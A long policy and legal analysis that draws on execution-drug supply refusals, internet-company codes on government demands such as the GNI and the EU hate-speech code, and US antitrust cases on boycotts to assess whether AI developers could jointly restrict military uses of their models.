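Arkansas scheduled eight executions for April 2017, before its supply of one execution drug, midazolam, expired at the end of the month. It had bought another, the paralytic vecuronium bromide, from McKesson, a medical distributor that had agreed to Pfizer's restrictions. McKesson (2017) said the prison department had let it believe the drug was for medical use. When the company learned otherwise, officials promised to return the drug. McKesson paid a full refund, but the state kept the drug.

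A judge barred the state from using the vecuronium on 14 April. McKesson withdrew its suit the next day because a federal judge had stopped all the executions, and refiled when an appeals court let them proceed. A second judge ruled for the company on 19 April, and the Arkansas Supreme Court suspended that order a day later. The state executed four of the eight men that month. The other four obtained stays of execution, according to the American Bar Association.

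The state's lawyer argued in court that McKesson "made a mistake but cannot unwind the transaction", the Portland Press Herald reported. The courts never issued a final ruling on that argument. The vecuronium expired on 1 March 2018, and both sides asked the state's supreme court to end the case, according to the Associated Press' *Arkansas, company seek to dismiss case over execution drug* (2018). The court dismissed the case as moot in April.

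Alvogen, which made Nevada's midazolam, was more successful. In July 2018, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez blocked the drug's use less than nine hours before the state was due to execute Scott Dozier, as PBS News' *Nevada judge halts execution after objections from drug company* (2018) reported. She accepted that the execution would do "irreparable harm" to Alvogen's reputation as a maker of life-saving drugs, according to Amnesty International (2021).

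After hearing evidence, Gonzalez issued a longer-lasting order in September. The prisons director testified that he had disregarded letters from three manufacturers. Text messages supported Alvogen's claim of a scheme, and the prisons' pharmacy director knew that the distributor had offered the midazolam by mistake. Gonzalez ruled that the state had used "subterfuge" and had knowingly violated Alvogen's property rights, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

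Nevada appealed, with support from 15 other states. But Dozier killed himself in prison in 2019, and no other execution was scheduled. The Nevada Supreme Court lifted the order as moot in *State Vs. Alvogen, Inc* (2019), noting that the midazolam would expire in January. In April 2020, Alvogen and two other manufacturers took back their expired drugs and refunded the state, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Battle over drugs for Nevada execution ends with no decision*.

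Neither state's supreme court decided whether a manufacturer's resale restriction binds a government that buys from a middleman. Gonzalez ruled for Alvogen, but the ruling depended on the state's bad faith, so a state that bought openly from a willing distributor would have had a better defence. Delay mattered more than legal principle in both cases. Arkansas's drug had expired by the time its appeal ended, and Nevada's had about three months left, with no execution scheduled.

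AI developers have one advantage over the drug makers, because they usually license access to a model and keep ownership, so a government could not simply say that it had bought the product. But an order like Gonzalez's would be hard to get against the Pentagon. If a developer sued the Pentagon for copyright infringement, for example, federal law would let the developer recover money but not get an order to stop the infringement.

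### Executions since the refusals

These are the yearly US totals in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026):

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 37 | 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 |
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
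| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |

Executions had already fallen by more than half before any of the drug makers' refusals, from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, so the refusals may explain only part of the later fall to 20 in 2016. The earlier decline averaged just under 7 percent a year. At that rate, there would have been about 30 executions in 2016 and 25 in 2019, when the actual number was 22. The total from 2011 to 2019 would have been about 298, compared with the actual 278.

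This calculation is crude, and a different starting year would change the gap. It also assumes that the earlier causes continued to have the same effect. Juries were imposing fewer death sentences and several states were abolishing the penalty, so some decline was likely without the refusals. The low totals of 2020 and 2021 are weak evidence about drug supply because the pandemic delayed state executions. Ten of the 17 executions in 2020 were federal.

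Individual states provide better evidence. Ohio said in 2015 that it was delaying all executions until at least 2017 because it could not get the drugs, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*. A drug shortage was probably also the main cause of South Carolina's long gap in executions, although a state that is unsure about executing people may also find a shortage convenient. The refusals can be credited with delays like these, and some prisoners will have lived longer or had their sentences overturned in the meantime. There is no good evidence that the refusals ended the death penalty anywhere.

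Executions rose to 47 in 2025, the highest total since 2009, while the restrictions were still in place. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) reported that Florida carried out 19 of them and that the total elsewhere was close to the previous year's. The centre's director attributed the national increase to pressure from the Trump administration and to state officials who went along with it, according to Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). In November 2026, Florida set a state record with its 20th execution of the year. Its standard protocol uses etomidate, rocuronium bromide and potassium acetate. All three are on Pfizer's restricted list, but the state has still been able to get them, from suppliers it keeps secret.

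### Could AI developers deny more?

A joint refusal by AI developers would probably deny the government more than the drug makers' refusal did, at least at first. An execution takes 5 to 10 grams of pentobarbital, an old drug that a compounding pharmacist can prepare. No small supplier can make a frontier model to order, because training one takes enormous computing power and scarce expertise. The Pentagon would also want regular updates. If every leading developer refused, the best substitute would be much worse than the model it replaced.

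Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, could narrow that gap. The Pentagon could run one on its own servers and train it further on classified data without asking the developer. The licence might forbid some uses, but enforcing it would be like a drug maker trying to recover a vial from a prison. Open-weight models can weaken a refusal without matching the best closed models, because tasks such as sorting bulk location data may not require the most capable model.

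Developers that keep their models on their own servers have better controls than Lundbeck had. They can screen individual requests and withdraw access later, whereas Lundbeck could only approve an order before it shipped. Developers lose that advantage on an isolated classified network. Google cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models there, much as secrecy laws kept drug makers from tracing their products. Unlike a drug, a model also has no expiry date, although it gradually falls behind newer ones.

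The drug makers also faced less pressure from the governments they refused than Anthropic did. States had no equivalent of the Defense Production Act, and they mostly looked for other sources instead of punishing the companies. The Justice Department likewise bought from a willing firm in 2019.

Foreign law would help American AI developers less than it helped drug makers. Italy had leverage over Hospira because the factory was in Italy, and the EU could require licences only for goods leaving its territory. Most leading AI developers are American and can supply the Pentagon from servers in the United States. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A foreign government could still attach conditions to models or computing services that the Pentagon obtained from its territory, and those conditions would matter more if an important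 developer or data centre were there. For models built and run in the United States, comparable legal backing would have to come from Congress.

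## Internet companies' codes on government demands

The drug makers refused separately, but internet companies have written shared codes on how to deal with governments. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), launched in 2008, commits its members to resist demands that violate their users' rights. Two later arrangements, an EU code on hate speech and a forum for sharing data on terrorist material, help companies remove content that governments object to. Both followed European threats of legislation. Google, Microsoft and Facebook joined all three, so differences between the companies cannot explain why the codes work in such contrasting ways.

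### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist, used a Yahoo account to send a New York website his notes on official instructions to the press about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Chinese investigators asked Yahoo for information about the account, and Yahoo gave it to them. A court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison. Yahoo said it had obeyed Chinese law.

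Members of the US Congress were angry with the companies. In 2006 Representative Chris Smith introduced a bill to restrict what American internet companies could hand over to repressive governments, and in 2007 a House committee publicly questioned Yahoo's chief executive. Meanwhile, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were negotiating with human rights groups, academics and investors over a code that became the GNI. This code also followed a threat of legislation, but Congress wanted the companies to resist other governments.

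### What members must do when a government makes a demand

Under the Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles*, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights. Where the two conflict, companies should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm. The principles do not require companies to break the law, and some human rights groups refused to sign partly because of this compromise. eWeek argued that no company would have joined otherwise, since a company that must disobey local law cannot do business in many countries.

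The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* require a member to insist that government officials follow their own country's legal procedures when they demand personal information or content restrictions. The member asks for a written demand that explains the legal basis and carries the name, title and signature of an authorised official, and it keeps a record of any oral demand. It then reads the demand as narrowly as it can, for example by limiting compliance to users inside that country. A senior manager signs off on the procedure.

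If a demand looks unlawful or too broad, a member can ask officials to change it, seek help from other authorities or human rights groups, or go to court. The guidelines require these steps only "in appropriate cases" and allow a company to consider the cost and its chances of winning. Members must also publish their general policies on government demands and notify users when they block content on a government's orders.

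These steps might not have saved Shi. The investigators' request, later published by the Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group, was in writing and named a suspected crime, the illegal provision of state secrets abroad. A more cautious company would have recognised that China used this charge against dissidents, but would have had little chance of defeating the request in a Chinese court. The guidelines would have been more useful earlier, because they call for a human rights assessment before a company enters a risky market. Yahoo later made such an assessment before launching a Vietnamese-language service, and decided to run it from Singapore, where Vietnamese police could not simply order local staff to hand over data.

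### How the assessments work

Outside assessors check whether member companies follow the rules. The Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) describes the process for 11 companies in 2021 and 2022. Each company hired an assessor accredited by the GNI, who spent up to six months reading internal documents and interviewing staff, and examined about eight cases. Non-company members of the GNI could suggest cases, but the company and its assessor agreed on the final list, and the assessor had to explain why any suggestion was left out.

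The company may draft parts of the assessor's report, but the assessor must verify the facts. A law firm removes anything that might cause antitrust problems before the report goes to the GNI's board, which had 10 members from companies and 12 others. The board questions the assessor and then the company. The company's representatives leave the room while the remaining board members vote in secret.

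The board decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to implement the principles "with improvement over time". It does not judge how the company handled individual cases. A company could therefore pass after giving a government a journalist's data, if it had reasonable procedures and was improving them.

Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* reports that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all passed the first full round of Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessments, published in January 2014. The 2021 and 2022 round covered 88 cases, 39 of which concerned a specific government request. A single company may receive thousands of requests in that time, and the GNI warns that its sample cannot support conclusions about the rest.

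Recent published findings are mostly about management. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) lists the six companies that completed assessments in 2025: Verizon, MTN, Wikimedia, Google, Meta and Zoom. The GNI recommended that Zoom create a senior human rights function, that MTN simplify its guidance for regional staff, and that Wikimedia write standard procedures for answering governments. These recommendations are sensible, but outsiders cannot learn from them how often a company refused a government demand.

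### Did the code change what companies did?

In its letter resigning from the GNI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2013), a digital rights group, credited "initiatives like the GNI" with making internet companies more aware of censorship and surveillance. It said that many large companies now published transparency reports, which give the number of government demands they receive, and that GNI members handled human rights cases on their services faster. The Centre for Internet and Society's *GNI Assessment Finds ICT Companies Protect User Privacy and Freedom of Expression* reported that Google had published such reports since 2010 and that Microsoft issued two in 2013.

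The GNI probably deserves only part of the credit for this. Twitter published its first transparency report in 2012 without being a member, and companies had other reasons to reassure users. Yahoo's decision on Vietnam is better evidence because the company reached it through the kind of assessment the code requires.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) admits in *The Operation of the GNI Principles* that its members' joint efforts may not improve what governments do, "especially in difficult jurisdictions". Telenor, a Norwegian phone company and GNI member, faced this problem in Myanmar after the 2021 coup. The military wanted it to activate interception equipment, and Telenor chose to sell its Myanmar business instead. Telenor avoided operating the equipment itself, but the records of millions of customers went to less scrupulous owners, including a local company with reported military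 links.

Membership is also voluntary. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) had 90 members in 2023, not all of them companies, since academics, investors and civil society organisations can also join. Companies can join as observers without an independent assessment, according to the GNI's *Assessment FAQ*. The guidelines call for an assessment every two years, but Google's fourth was in the 2021 and 2022 round and its fifth was in 2025.

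### Secret orders and the EFF's resignation

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about its surveillance programmes. One programme, PRISM, collected communications from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and other companies. Another, BULLRUN, weakened encryption. The companies could not discuss the secret orders they had received, even with the human rights groups that were also members of the GNI.

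The EFF resigned on 10 October, saying it could no longer sign joint statements that depended on what companies told it about their security. It also doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", could uncover weaknesses that governments had secretly introduced. It did not accuse the companies of lying, and it acknowledged that many of them disliked the secrecy and were asking for permission to say more.

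Three months later the GNI published the assessments that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had passed. Its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) states that the companies withheld some information by claiming attorney-client privilege. The 2021 and 2022 assessors faced the same limit, along with legal bans on disclosing certain national security orders. They all told the board that they had enough access, often because they could interview staff or read documents on a company's screens. Such access may be enough to judge a company's procedures, but an assessor cannot tell whether the company followed them in a case it is not allowed to disclose.

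Secrecy can also hide resistance. Court papers unsealed in 2014 showed that Yahoo had refused a US surveillance order in 2007 and fought it before a secret court. The government sought a fine of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost its appeal in August 2008, two months before the GNI's launch. Yahoo was one of the GNI's founders and had done what its principles recommend, but few people outside the company and the government knew. Yahoo therefore got no public support, and other companies could not learn from its arguments or join the case.

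In July 2013 the GNI publicly joined companies and campaigners in asking the US government for more openness (Global Network Initiative, 2013). After several companies sued, the Justice Department agreed in January 2014 to let them publish the approximate number of national security orders they received. These numbers don't show whether the orders were lawful or whether the companies challenged any of them.

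### The EU hate speech code

After terrorist attacks in late 2015, EU regulators warned of huge fines and possible criminal penalties if companies did not quickly remove extremist and hateful content, according to a summary of law professor Danielle Citron's argument published by the Cato Institute. On 31 May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct with the European Commission. They promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove the material where necessary. Two digital rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, had already lost patience with the talks because the Commission had kept civil society out of the drafting.

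Under the code, companies check a reported post against their own rules first and consult national law only where necessary. No judge has to find the post illegal. A company's rules usually apply worldwide, so removing a post under them can hide it from people in countries where it is lawful.

The Commission measured compliance by having outside groups report posts and record how the companies responded. In the first test, in late 2016, the companies reviewed 40 percent of the reports within 24 hours and removed 28 percent of the reported posts. By early 2018 they reviewed 82 percent within 24 hours and removed 70 percent. By 2022 both figures had fallen to about 64 percent. Anyone could compare the companies' speed, which the GNI does not make possible. But the tests did not measure how many lawful posts the companies took down, so a company could improve its score by reviewing posts less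 carefully.

### The shared database of fingerprints

In December 2016 the same four companies announced a shared database for recognising terrorist images and videos. The next year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the database.

Suppose a member finds a recruitment video that breaks its rules. Its software converts the video into a hash, a string of numbers used to identify it. This kind of hash stays nearly the same if someone crops or compresses the material. PDQ, a common method for images, produces 256 binary digits, and engineers typically treat two images as a match if no more than about 31 digits differ. The member adds the hash to the database with a label for the type of content, but does not upload the video or the user's personal details.

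Other members' software then compares new uploads with the list. When it finds a match, each company decides under its own rules whether to delete the post, send it to a human reviewer or leave it up. The forum does not order removals. But reviewing every match takes time and staff, so companies under pressure to act quickly have good reason to let software delete the posts.

A hash match shows that two files look alike, not why someone posted them. The same clip might appear in propaganda, a news report or an archive of evidence for a war crimes trial. Outsiders cannot check the database for errors because they cannot see the original material from its hash.

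### Citron on censorship creep

Citron (2018) begins *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* with Senator Joseph Lieberman's 2008 demand that YouTube remove hundreds of Al-Qaeda training videos. Lieberman had earlier threatened the video game industry with a federal ratings commission. YouTube resisted, and could do so safely because American free speech law made legislation unlikely to succeed. Eight years later, YouTube signed the EU code. Citron attributes the change to European threats and, in her abstract, calls it "a bowing to governmental pressure".

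Citron expects rules made this way to spread. Terms such as "hate speech" and "extremist material" are vague, so officials can try to apply them to opinions they dislike, and European lawmakers were already pressing companies to ban "fake news" too. A shared database makes this worse because one company's decision reaches all the others. Because companies act under their own terms of service, the affected speaker often has no government order to challenge. She proposes clear definitions, detailed public reporting of government requests, and ombudsmen who can review what companies put in the database.

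The forum's later history supports part of her prediction. In its early years the database concentrated on groups on a United Nations sanctions list. The forum added material from certain attacks after the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, and in 2021 it decided to include attackers' manifestos and links to terrorist material. These additions broadened the database but still concern violent extremism, so they are much weaker evidence that governments will use it against ordinary political opinion.

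### Douek's "content cartels" and the case for coordination

In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek examines arrangements in which platforms jointly remove material or users without adequate outside oversight, which she calls content cartels. Users may not know that a shared database led to the deletion of their post, and they can complain only to the platform that deleted it. Agreement among platforms can also make a decision look more legitimate than it is, when smaller companies have just adopted the largest companies' choices. If every major platform makes the same mistake, the speaker has no major platform left to use.

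The Christchurch attack is the best argument for cooperating anyway. The gunman killed 51 people and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. The company said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, including 1.2 million blocked at upload. People kept altering the video to avoid detection, so Facebook shared the digital fingerprints of more than 800 versions with other companies. A small website could not have found all those versions alone, and removing the video from one platform would have achieved little if it stayed on others.

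Douek accepts that some problems need cooperation and asks for independent oversight and a way to correct mistakes. That seems right. The case for a shared database is strong when the material is easy to define, as with one known video or images of child abuse, and weakens as defining it takes more judgement. Similarly, developers under an AI code could share information about hackers who misuse their models without much risk to lawful users, but a shared list of suspect customers would need far more oversight.

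### Why the codes work differently

Officials pushed for all of these codes, so government involvement alone does not explain the difference. The GNI's members were resisting governments such as China's, and Congress supported them. The EU code's members were trying to satisfy the same authorities that threatened to punish them. The GNI lost the advantage of having its members' own government on its side in 2013, when the troubling orders turned out to come from the US government. American AI developers dealing with the Pentagon would face that problem from the start, because their own government would be making the demands.

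The codes also commit companies to different responses to pressure. A GNI member must slow down, ask for the legal basis and consider going to court. A signatory of the EU code promises to act within a day, usually without a legal order. These duties can conflict. Under the GNI's guidelines, members should not make voluntary agreements that limit users' rights in ways its principles do not allow, yet Google, Microsoft and Facebook were members when they signed the EU code. They could argue that human rights law lets governments restrict hate speech. Even so, the GNI guideline did not make them wait for a court to decide which posts were illegal.

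A company that gives in to informal pressure from officials by enforcing or changing its own terms of use may never receive a formal demand, so much of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) procedure does not apply. This problem had already appeared in 2010, when several companies cut off WikiLeaks, which was publishing leaked US diplomatic cables, while American officials were denouncing it. The GNI's *Statement on WikiLeaks and the Implications for Companies* (2010) defended companies' freedom to set their own terms but said they should apply them openly and consistently.

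Each code makes compliance visible to different people. The GNI lets human rights experts look inside a company but tells the public little about individual cases. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Reports* says that anonymity helps members keep resisting governments. The EU publishes scores that reward removal. The contents of GIFCT's database are visible mainly to the companies that use it. *Our Impact in 2025* names YouTube as chair of GIFCT's board and describes events held with Canadian and United Nations counter-terrorism officials. Such events are reasonable for a counter-terrorism group, but they give officials regular opportunities to ask for more, and outsiders cannot easily follow what is asked. If an AI standards body logged officials' requests, it would also need to publish what members did in response, since either record alone could hide a concession.

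### What a similar clause would require of an AI developer

The GNI has begun to work on AI, and *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports on its members' discussion of demands for users' data and government restrictions on AI content. AI companies may hold users' prompts, conversation histories and inferences about them. In a child safety case, police asked a company to identify a ChatGPT user from particular prompts, a request Abdalla considers appropriate. A company can limit what it might have to disclose by storing less, as Yahoo did by keeping data out of Vietnam. But a developer cannot protect its use restrictions that way, because the government wants the model itself.

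Suppose a US intelligence agency sends a developer a classified order to supply its model for analysing purchased location data about Americans, a use the developer's contract forbids. A clause based on the Global Network Initiative's guidelines would require the developer to ask for a written order that cites the statute it relies on and names the responsible official. Senior managers with security clearances would review the order. The developer would supply no more than the order required, perhaps for one system and a fixed period, and keep the restriction for everyone else. If the order seemed unlawful, the developer would ask the agency to withdraw or narrow it, and would consider challenging it in court, where a judge could hear the case in secret.

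If the developer lost in court, the clause would let it comply. It would not have to give up the contract or tell other members what had happened, and telling them might be a crime. Developers who were not told could not support it, and might receive the same order without knowing that a court had already considered it. This kind of clause slows coercion and leaves a record, but it does not commit developers to refuse together.

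The clause would also have to cover contracts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a demand, backed by threats, that it accept new terms, and a company that signs such terms has technically agreed to them voluntarily. The closest GNI rule bans voluntary agreements that conflict with GNI's principles. An AI version could forbid members to sign a contract allowing "any lawful use" unless it separately bans the uses listed in the code. Without that rule, a developer could follow every procedure for a government order and still give up its restrictions in the next negotiation.

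Google and Microsoft were members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) when they accepted the Pentagon's terms. The GNI's principles cover only freedom of expression and privacy, so they don't apply to autonomous weapons. Surveillance is closer to their scope, but the guidelines define a user as someone using a publicly available communications service. An American whose location data the Pentagon buys and analyses with Gemini may not be using any Google service. An AI code would need to protect the people a model is used on as well as the people who use it.

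Checking compliance would be harder than it was for the internet companies. Yahoo knew whose data it had handed over, whereas Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. An assessor with a security clearance could read the contract and any classified orders, and check whether the developer had asked for a legal basis or gone to court. But the assessor would need access to the government's own records to find out whether analysts had respected the restriction.

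The government could also refuse to clear the assessor, or withdraw the clearance after an unwelcome finding. To address this, a code could require each member to certify every year that it had kept the shared restrictions, and treat a missing certificate as a failure to comply. A member under a secret order could then stay silent instead of lying, and other developers and the public would learn that something had changed. But government lawyers might argue that the silence itself revealed classified information, and the standards body would need a court ruling before it could rely on this method.

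## The Washington trial lawyers' boycott and antitrust limits on joint refusal

In September 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., jointly refused to take government-paid cases, and won a pay rise within two weeks. The Supreme Court later held that their agreement was illegal. The case is an awkward precedent for AI developers who want to refuse the Pentagon together, because the lawyers, like the developers, were competing suppliers with a government customer and a widely supported cause.

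### The strike

The District of Columbia paid private lawyers to defend people who could not afford their own. More than 1,200 lawyers had registered for the work, but only about 100 did it regularly, according to Quimbee's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*. The job paid $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work. Bar groups had complained since the 1970s that these rates were too low.

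At a meeting of their association, the regulars agreed to take no new cases until the District paid more. Most stopped taking new cases on 6 September. Within ten days, officials warned the mayor that the criminal courts were close to collapse. The council raised the rate to $35 on 20 September, and the lawyers went back to work the next day.

The Federal Trade Commission then filed a complaint against the association and four of its officers. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the commission's administrative judge wanted to dismiss the complaint, but the commissioners ruled the boycott illegal and ordered the lawyers not to start another. An appeals court set the order aside because the boycott also carried a political message, and it required the commission to prove that the lawyers had significant market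 power. The Supreme Court held that the commission did not have to prove this.

### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. But a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the court does not consider the competitors' reasons for it.

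Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the 1990 opinion, put the lawyers' boycott in the per se category. He compared the rule to a speed limit, which the police can enforce without proving that a particular driver endangered anyone. The lawyers had argued that better pay would give poor defendants better representation, but he held that a good social purpose did not make the restraint any less unlawful.

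All nine justices agreed that the boycott restrained trade, but three would not have condemned it without proof of market power. One of the three, Justice Harry Blackmun, pointed out that the government was the only buyer and had power over the lawyers' profession. He thought the strike might have succeeded through political persuasion. The Pentagon has similar advantages over AI developers because it can threaten to compel supply, but the majority did not accept Blackmun's argument.

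### Would a refusal over uses be treated like a refusal over price?

The lawyers wanted more money, whereas AI developers that refused to sell models for mass surveillance would give up revenue. In ruling against the lawyers, the U.S. Supreme Court described their boycott as "designed to exact higher prices from the government". A later court could limit the ruling to boycotts with that aim.

On the other hand, the justices condemned the strike as a restraint on output as well as price. If every developer agrees not to supply models for a particular use, output for that use falls to zero. Felstead similarly argues that a court could see an agreement among AI developers to pause development as an output restriction, whatever their reasons for it.

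*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is a better guide. Dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which wanted them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers would misjudge cases from X-rays alone and refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule, which it said was mostly limited, in boycott cases, to powerful firms that try to stop suppliers or customers from dealing with a competitor. But it still ruled against the dentists, without a detailed study of the market, because they had jointly withheld something their customers wanted and had shown no benefit to competition.

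A court would probably treat a joint use restriction in much the same way. It would not hold the agreement automatically illegal, but the developers would have to justify an agreement that denied the Pentagon terms some of them would have offered separately.

Safety would be the obvious justification for a joint refusal by AI developers, but *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) suggests that it would fail. The engineers' code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. Stevens, who wrote that opinion too, called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead quotes. Many products, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can hurt people, and Stevens did not think courts should let their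 makers avoid competition for that reason.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. That argument supports a pause to prevent a disaster better than it supports a ban on analysing purchased location data.

The engineers' case also weakens the reliability argument for a weapons restriction. Anthropic could safely make that argument about its own product, but if competitors agree on the same judgement and refuse to sell, they take the decision away from a customer that tests the models itself. The engineers and dentists both lost after claiming that their customers could not be trusted to choose well.

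Developers would do better with a justification based on competition. They might argue that a shared restriction makes ordinary customers more willing to use AI, because they can trust that no leading developer's models will help spy on them. A court would ask why each company could not earn that trust with its own policy.

### Political boycotts

The best precedent for the developers is a boycott in Mississippi. In 1966, black residents of Claiborne County stopped buying from white merchants. Their demands included desegregation and the hiring of black police officers. The merchants sued, and the state courts held the organisers liable for the lost business. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 1982, ruling that a peaceful boycott for political change is protected expression, according to *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co. (1982)* in Middle Tennessee State University's free speech encyclopedia.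 The protection extended to people who helped enforce the boycott. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, the merchants could not recover damages from "store watchers" merely for standing outside shops and writing down the names of black customers.

Stevens also wrote this opinion, and in 1990 he explained that it did not help the trial lawyers because they wanted an economic advantage for themselves, while the boycotters in the earlier case had wanted only "the equal respect and equal treatment" that the Constitution guaranteed (quoted by MTSU).

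AI developers could say that they too wanted no advantage, since nobody in the dispute with the Pentagon asked for a higher price. But a shared code has a commercial purpose, which is to stop rivals from taking the business of a company that refuses. A prosecutor could find that purpose stated in almost any argument for a code.

Courts have sometimes treated boycotts leniently when they had no commercial motive. In *Missouri v. NOW* (1980), Missouri sued the National Organization for Women, which was urging groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. *A Market Power Test for Noncommercial Boycotts* reports that an appeals court held this politically motivated boycott exempt from the Sherman Act. But the groups were customers for hotel rooms and, unlike AI developers, did not compete with one another to sell anything.

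In 1980 the dockworkers' union refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. An American importer sued, and in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982) the Supreme Court ruled against the union, although its motive was entirely political and its members gained nothing. The case was about labour law, so it does not settle the antitrust question, but it shows that suppliers cannot count on free speech protection just because they refuse work on principle.

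### Lobbying and standards

Competitors have much more freedom to lobby together. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), companies that jointly ask for a law do not violate the Sherman Act, even if the law would hurt their rivals. AI developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to ban the military from using AI for mass surveillance. They could also file joint briefs, because later cases extended this protection to petitions to courts and agencies.

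The trial lawyers claimed this immunity because they too had wanted legislation, in their case to raise their fees. Stevens rejected the claim because the lawyers had restricted competition themselves to get a law, whereas the railroads had asked for a law that would restrict it. Developers could similarly campaign for limits on surveillance, but could not claim the immunity if they withheld their models until Congress acted.

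The immunity does not automatically cover industry standards either. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a company wanted the National Electrical Code to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. A private association wrote the code, but many states and cities adopted it as law. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and paid their expenses. The plastic proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that they had been lobbying the governments that would adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body whose members included companies with an economic interest in the result.

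The justices noted that agreeing on a product standard amounts to agreeing not to make, distribute or buy certain products. Courts nevertheless usually judge standards by the rule of reason, because a good standard can make products safer and easier to compare. This tolerance depends on the standard resting on expert judgement and on the standards body having rules that stop companies with a stake in the outcome from controlling the process. *Mixed-Motive Boycotts* describes the danger that competitors will use "less than objective" standards to exclude a rival.

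An AI standards body would be vulnerable to an antitrust challenge if only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic voted on its rules, because xAI or a smaller developer could argue that the rules reflected its competitors' interests. A rule based on a measurement, such as how often a model misidentifies a vehicle in an image, would be easier to defend than one based on a judgment that a lawful use is unacceptable.

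### Four arrangements, from safest to riskiest

These ratings apply the cases to arrangements that no court has yet considered.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment in court | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer publishes its own, similar policy | No violation unless there is evidence of an agreement | Low |
| Developers adopt a common testing standard | Rule of reason, with close attention to procedure | Low to moderate |
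| A body publishes a model contract clause that members may use or ignore | Rule of reason, unless members have secretly agreed to use it | Moderate |
| Developers agree not to sell without the clause | Quick condemnation or per se illegality | High |

A case under section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts do not treat competitors' tacit coordination as a violation. The drug makers that refused to supply drugs for executions faced little antitrust risk because each had its own reasons for refusing.

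Courts can more easily infer an agreement when a decision makes sense only if competitors do the same. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He asked them to make cheaper cinemas raise their prices and stop showing double features. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found this was enough evidence of a conspiracy. A developer that announces it will refuse the Pentagon "if the others do" risks a similar inference. The company would be safer giving its own reasons and adopting the restriction unconditionally.

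Developers could agree on a common test of a model's reliability in weapons systems and publish the results, leaving the Pentagon to decide what to buy. A federal statute requires courts to judge a standards organisation's work by the rule of reason, but it protects the organisation more fully than its member companies. The antitrust risk rises if the organisation can also penalise members for selling a model with a poor score, as the broadcasters' association could penalise stations.

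Trade associations often publish standard contracts, which save members and customers the cost of drafting their own. A model clause could define mass surveillance, including whether the term covers purchased data. Each developer would have to remain free to change the clause or leave it out. If the association kept a list of members that used the clause and pressed the others to adopt it, a court might infer that the members had agreed with one another to use it.

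In the 1920s, ten distributors that supplied about 60 percent of the films shown in the United States agreed to deal with cinemas only on a standard contract that required arbitration of disputes. In *Paramount Famous Lasky Corp. v. United States* (1930), the Supreme Court found the agreement illegal because it prevented cinemas from bargaining over terms. The Court ruled this way even though it accepted that arbitration might suit the industry and that the distributors had spent six years working out the contract.

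This arrangement would do the most to stop the Pentagon from finding a substitute supplier. But the features that make an agreement effective are also the best evidence against it. Felstead observes, in discussing pauses, that commitments, verification and penalties for breaking the agreement all help prove that it exists and what its terms are.

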